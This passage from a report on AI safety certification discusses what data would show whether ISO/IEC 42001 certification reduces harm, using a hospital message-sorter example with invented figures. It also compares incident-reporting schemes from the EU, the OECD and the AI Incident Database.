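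An official investigation can reveal much more. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Because transport authorities had published detailed reports, the researcher could identify 24 sources of risk, including some in the company's organisation and culture. A database of such investigations could show which safeguards were missing, but working out how often their absence led to harm would also require figures on how much the systems were used.

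### What a decisive dataset would contain

To find out whether compliance is enough, researchers would need records from deployments that went well as well as those that failed. Each record could cover one deployment for one month. For a hospital's message sorter, it might contain:

| Information | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | ISO/IEC 42001, with dates and whether it covers the sorter | Identify which deployments the certificate covers |
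| Safeguards | Tested on local messages; nurses read every message | Separate tailoring from certification |
| Amount of use | 10,000 messages, about 800 describing hazards | Calculate a rate |
| Harms and near misses | Hazards missed, length of delay, injuries | Compare results |
| Setting | Patients' ages and languages, number of nurses | Compare similar deployments |

The most useful comparison would divide deployments into four groups. The invented results below show the number of emergencies per 10,000 messages that waited more than a day.

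| | Not certified | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| General safeguards only | 40 | 30 |
| General and tailored safeguards | 15 | 12 |

Here, certification helps in both rows, but tailoring helps more, and even certified hospitals gain a lot from tailoring. If the two numbers in the right-hand column were equal, tailoring would add nothing for a certified hospital, but the hospital would still have to decide whether 12 delayed emergencies were acceptable.

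Such a table could understate the effect of certification. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess risks in their own setting, so a hospital may test the sorter on its own patients' messages because it is preparing for the audit. Researchers should also check whether hospitals add tailored safeguards after they begin seeking certification.

Studies of whether certification improves safety would have to account for a problem Viswanathan and colleagues found in workplace safety, where safer firms were more likely to seek certificates. Records from before certification would help, but a lottery would be better. A health authority could offer to pay for certification at 200 hospitals and randomly choose which 100 go first. Independent clinicians should count the missed emergencies, so that hospitals don't appear less safe just because they keep better records.

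Serious harms may be too rare for such a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, researchers would need roughly 350 harms in the uncertified group and 280 in the certified one. If one deployment in 20 caused a serious harm each year, they would have to follow about 7,000 deployments in each group for a year, and more if the harms were concentrated in a few organisations. Missed emergencies are much more common. In the earlier example, the clinic network South alone missed 240 a month, so a study of one type of tool might need only dozens or hundreds of hospitals.

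### Work on incident reporting

Some of this information could come from incident reports, but Sidhu and colleagues found that the main reporting schemes define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the EU's definition of a serious incident generally requires actual harm. If an AI system for sorting patients missed a heart attack and a nurse noticed in time, the hospital would have nothing to report under the EU's definition. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically because they reveal dangers before anyone gets hurt.

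The schemes also differ in the details they cover. The European Commission's draft form has fields for a product's number in an EU database and its software version. If certification bodies published which products their certificates covered, researchers could use those details to match incidents with certificates. The OECD's framework covers in more detail how and where the organisation was using the system. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes collecting more technical documents.

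Sidhu and colleagues propose a common template, with a short initial report and fuller ones as the investigation proceeds. Reporters would mark each fact as known, estimated or unknown. Sidhu and colleagues also want organisations to record how many people an incident affected and how long it lasted. This would improve the data on harm, but a deployer would still have to supply the total number of cases its system had handled.

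Companies have a strong reason not to share incident records. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. After eight years, the network of companies and governments that McGregor hoped would share incident data has not developed. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer without giving outside researchers any more data.

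McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, because they already have experience sharing information about software weaknesses. In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9333, a bill to define terms such as "incident" and "hazard" and prepare for federal reporting. The standards bodies ETSI and ISO are also working on AI incident standards, which grew out of the OECD's framework. If incident reporting starts with security, researchers may learn whether certified companies lose less data long before they learn whether certified hospitals miss fewer emergencies.

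Hospitals could start sooner by pooling their own figures. Each already knows how many messages it receives and whether it has a certificate. If its nurses read every message, it can also count the emergencies that the sorter failed to flag.
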